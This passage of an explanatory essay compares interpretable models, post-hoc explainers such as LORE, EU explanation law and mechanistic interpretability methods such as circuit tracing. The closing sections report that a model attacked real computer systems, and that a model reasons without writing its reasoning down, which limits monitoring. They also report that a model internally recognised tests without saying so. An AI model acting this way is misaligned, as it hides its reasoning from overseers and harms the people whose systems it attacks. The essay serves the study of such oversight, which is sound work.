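Rudin accepts that neural networks have a clear advantage with images, and there she proposes building the explanation into the network. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. These comparisons determine the network's answer, although a viewer still can't see why it counts two throats as similar.

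All these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier and do not cover tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. They therefore can't show that interpretable models still match the best black boxes on tabular data. A lender would have to compare the two kinds of model on its own data.

### Who has to prove that a black box is needed

Rudin suggested two rules in 2018. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend now, because it depends on new measurements rather than her earlier results.

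Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that in criminal cases police and prosecutors should bear the burden of justifying any AI that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand. One of their examples is New York City's software for analysing mixed DNA samples. Accuracy problems were found after a federal judge ordered the release of its source code, and the software later went out of use. A Pennsylvania court refused a similar request about another DNA program, reasoning that the developer could not sell it "if it were available for free".

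The proposal allows exceptions. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) reports that Garrett and Rudin accept that the government may sometimes have a compelling case for a black box, for example in national security. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, also makes exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, and for problems where building an interpretable model is impractical.

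### The reply from Pisa

Giannotti's group answered Rudin briefly when it introduced LORE-SA in 2022. It called interpretable design "very promising" but "still in its infancy", and said that stable post-hoc explainers were urgently needed because opaque systems were already in use.

The claim that interpretable machine learning is in its infancy is hard to accept for tabular data. LORE-SA's surrogates come from CART, a decision-tree algorithm published in 1984, and Rudin and colleagues trace the field back to the 1950s. The claim is more reasonable for images and text. The point about systems already in use is stronger, though Rudin worries that explanations give black boxes extra authority and make their replacement less likely. Both could be right, and a regulator could require explanations of the old system and an interpretable model next time.

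The project did not prioritize interpretable design. The four families of methods that CORDIS presents as the project's main results all explain existing models.

Guidotti and Salvatore Ruggieri pointed out in 2019 that interpretable models also have stability problems. Rudin agrees that decision trees are unstable, but considers this an advantage because, if many different trees are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense.

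Instability does less harm in interpretable models than in LORE. Once a bank has chosen a tree, every applicant gets a decision and a reason from that tree, and an applicant who asks twice gets the same answer. With LORE, the reason can change while the bank's model stays the same. A bank could still choose the most innocent-looking of many equally accurate trees, but it would have to make its decisions with that tree, and an auditor could examine the rules it used.

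### When the explainer has something to gain

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the person giving the explanation benefits from a misleading one. They call a situation *cooperative* if everyone wants the same thing and *adversarial* if interests conflict. Developers debugging a model are in a cooperative situation, as is a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors. In an adversarial one, a customer refused a loan may want to show that the bank discriminated, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

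The bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying, because one decision has many plausible explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four explainers to the same prediction by the same model, trained on census data with 12 features. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, put the most weight on the ninth. For the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. No principle determines which of these a bank should give the customer.

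The bank can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Some explainers compare each case with a reference group, which the bank can also choose. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. An auditor might find deliberate tampering in the code, but would struggle to prove that a bank had chosen an ordinary setting for a bad reason.

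Deliberate deception is possible too: Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can build biased models whose explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues did not test LORE, but LORE gives a bank similar choices. The bank sets the distance measure, the size of the neighbourhood and the list of constraints. It could also run LORE's random search several times and send the customer the rule it liked best. LORE-SA is more stable, so repeating the search would help the bank less, and keeping only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes narrows the choice further. Even with both, the bank could still choose its settings to get the explanation it prefers.

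An outside examiner could check the bank's explanation, but only with permission to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation is then redundant, because the examiner could test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. They allow that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner, rather than the bank, designs and runs them. A regulator running LORE on a bank's model would meet this condition, but a bank giving a customer a LORE rule would not.

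The project has not clearly answered this objection. Its final report mentions algorithms for auditing and work on the privacy risks of explainers, but no safeguard against a provider who picks a convenient explanation.

### What European law requires

These problems reached the courts in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when she asked for more. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce its decision, and CK went to court again.

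In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reports that an expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. This would probably let her recalculate her own score. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. This check directly addresses the problem of explanations from interested parties. The proposed disclosure also resembles what Rudin's interpretable models offer, but an interpretable model doesn't help a customer if its owner keeps it secret.

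The European court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says this means explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. It adds that proceedings are closed where trade secrets prevent an open explanation.

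A rule from LORE only partly meets this standard. It is easy to understand, but it describes the surrogate's procedure, so a customer who challenges it may be disputing a decision tree that the bank never used. A counterfactual that the bank has checked on its real model is better because it is at least true of that model. Closed proceedings could help more if they gave a judge or regulator enough access to test the model itself.

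Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank would have to explain its own decision.

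It is unclear whether borrowers can use this right yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment published nine days earlier postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed chapter includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. Even when the right clearly applies, Article 86 does not require a bank to show that its explanation matches its model.

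## How mechanistic interpretability differs, and which problems it shares

A bank could check whether an explanation matches its model by looking inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* explains a neural network through its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Much of the recent work is on large language models. Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, is a good example to compare with LORE.

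| | LORE | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which conditions on the input lead to this decision, and which would change it? | Which internal steps lead from this prompt to this output? |
| Access | Queries | Weights and activations |
| Units of explanation | Named input columns, such as income | Features found inside the network, which researchers then label |
| Test of success | The surrogate agrees with the model's outputs | Changing an internal feature has the predicted effect |
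| Usual reader | A customer, doctor or auditor | A researcher or developer |

LORE and circuit tracing both explain a model after training, but only LORE is model-agnostic. Researchers have to train a new circuit-tracing tool for each network, which requires the network's weights. The tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on popular open-weights models. An outsider who can only query a company's private model can't use them on it.

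### Two possible confusions

Giannotti's grant also used the word "mechanistic", but in a different sense. According to CORDIS, she planned to study "mechanistic/physical models of complex system physics" that capture how the data behind particular deep-learning models arise. Such a model describes the process that produces the data, such as an infection spreading through a population. Mechanistic interpretability instead describes what a trained network does with that data.

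The project's "latent spaces" are part of the explainer, though the term can suggest the inside of the black box. In ABELE and LASTS, they come from a separate autoencoder. ILLUME's encoder is closer to the black box because it learns from the black box's decisions, but it doesn't use the black box's activations either. A rule about a number in one of these spaces therefore describes the explainer's representation of the case.

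CORDIS lists MAINLE, an extension of the project's rule-based methods that generates natural language. MAINLE addresses how to present an explanation, which is a different problem from finding out how a language model reaches its answer.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

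A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a much larger set of units called *features*. For layer ℓ, it computes:

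a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the layer's input and a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so most features are off at any moment. The second line sums the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones to give ŷ(ℓ), an estimate of the MLP's real output y(ℓ). Training minimises the squared difference between the two, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

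Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the passages that activate it. If nearly all of these are about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. They then group features that play similar roles.

The next step is to draw a graph of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. The team fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear:

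contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

A feature s contributes to a feature t by an amount equal to the activation of s multiplied by the strength of its connection to t. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. The sum of all such contributions determines whether "say Austin" passes its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps only the features and connections that most influence the answer.

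In the resulting graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but also uses a shortcut.

They then tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

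For the most direct test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly.

### What LORE could say about the same answer

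To use a LORE-style method here, somebody would first have to turn the prompt into columns, such as the city and the question. The method would vary these, record when the model answers "Austin", and fit a tree. The factual rule might be:

city = Dallas, question = capital of its state → Austin

A counterfactual rule might be that changing the city to Oakland changes the answer. Houston is also in Texas, so the tree would need another branch for it unless the user added a column for the state. With that column, the rule could become "state = Texas → Austin", which looks just like the middle step in the circuit. But a model that had memorised the right capital for each city separately would give the same answers, so the tree would be the same.

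For some purposes, the tree would still be more useful. It covers many prompts, while the graph covers one, and anyone who can query the model can check the tree. A user who only wants to know whether the model is reliable about Texan cities can test this by asking it about more of them. The internal steps matter more when two mechanisms would produce the same answers to every prompt tried so far but might produce different answers to a new one.

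Arithmetic shows what examining a model's internals can add. On "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiments support the existence of two pathways, but not the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself when the other is suppressed.

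### The replacement model is a surrogate too

The graph describes a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder replaces the original MLPs. This model is a surrogate, like LORE's tree, and can fail in similar ways.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder achieved 50%. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. LORE's fidelity of over 0.99 isn't comparable, because its tree chooses between two decisions, while a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. But a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half of these tokens can't simply take its place.

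For each prompt, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these corrections and the fixed attention patterns, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. As with ILLUME's "perfect fidelity", the match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

Error nodes at least show how much the graph leaves out, which a LORE rule does not. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error nodes. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

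A graph sometimes leaves out the part of the model's computation that matters. For example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs can also miss steps that depend on attention. In one example, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed a feature for the correct option leading to "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases.

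Here too, simplifying an explanation makes it less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no inputs to the important nodes came from errors or discarded nodes. The graph scored 0.70 at the default setting, which left 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

### What an intervention can establish

LORE also intervenes on a model, since it changes a case and runs the model again. This can show which inputs affect the output, but it can't test a claim about the steps between input and output. The Sacramento experiment tested such a claim by replacing the "Texas" features. If those features had played no part in the answer, replacing them should not have produced the capital of California.

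This also partly answers Rudin's complaint that an explanation can reproduce a model's decisions using different features. The transcoder has to match the original model's activity at every layer, not just its final answer, and the researchers test its features on the original model. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different mechanism from the original model's.

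The interventions have several weaknesses. A successful swap shows that some features can control an answer, but not that only those features can. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Transcoder activations are never negative in ordinary use, so this does more than switch a feature off and may put the model into an unusual state. The team usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

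Some apparent confirmations are also guaranteed by the procedure. It holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's actual output, which don't have this problem.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match in order). They then made the same changes to the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed normal activity better but matched the size of the effects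 less well. As with LORE, better agreement with the model's ordinary behaviour didn't guarantee a more faithful explanation.

### Different graphs for the same answer

Choosing a different kind of transcoder can also change the explanation. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to many later layers, while a feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph with each kind for the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

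The choice between per-layer and cross-layer graphs can change the content of an explanation as well as its length. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. The per-layer features also included a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, and this chain did not appear in the cross-layer graph. If the original model has such a chain, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

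The features also depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A researcher who wants a single "say during" unit has to combine several features by hand.

These comparisons change the method rather than the random seed, so they are closer to the problem of choosing between explainers, which worried Bordt and colleagues. They don't measure the instability between runs that LORE has.

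In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether transcoders are needed. The usual reason for training one is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread them across its neurons in overlapping combinations. A well-known piece of evidence is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. He attributes much of the confusion in that early model to its architecture and to weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements. He therefore favours studying the network directly over training and studying a second model.

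Two studies of language models support him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the Goodfire study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

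Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

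If this holds up, researchers could avoid the errors that come from a replacement model. They would still have to decide which neurons to group and how to describe them, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check addition features against every two-digit problem, and they found that they had mislabelled several after reading only example texts.

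### The state of the field in late 2026

A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

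Lindsey argues, in part, that outputs are becoming less informative. Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Investigators also need to know what led a model to misbehave, for example when it attacked real computer systems, and a method that examines only inputs and outputs could miss the cause.

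Some newer tools give simpler readings than a circuit graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version was better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

Individual neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering a model with individual neurons worked about as well as trained methods, though neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of those tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, and the neurons helped to show how. Checking only whether the model still answered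 dangerous questions could easily have missed this.

Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

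These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they bring back the problem of fidelity. Training rewards a description if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, but doesn't explicitly reward truth. It could therefore reward a false statement that reliably accompanied the same activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had good reason to check their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
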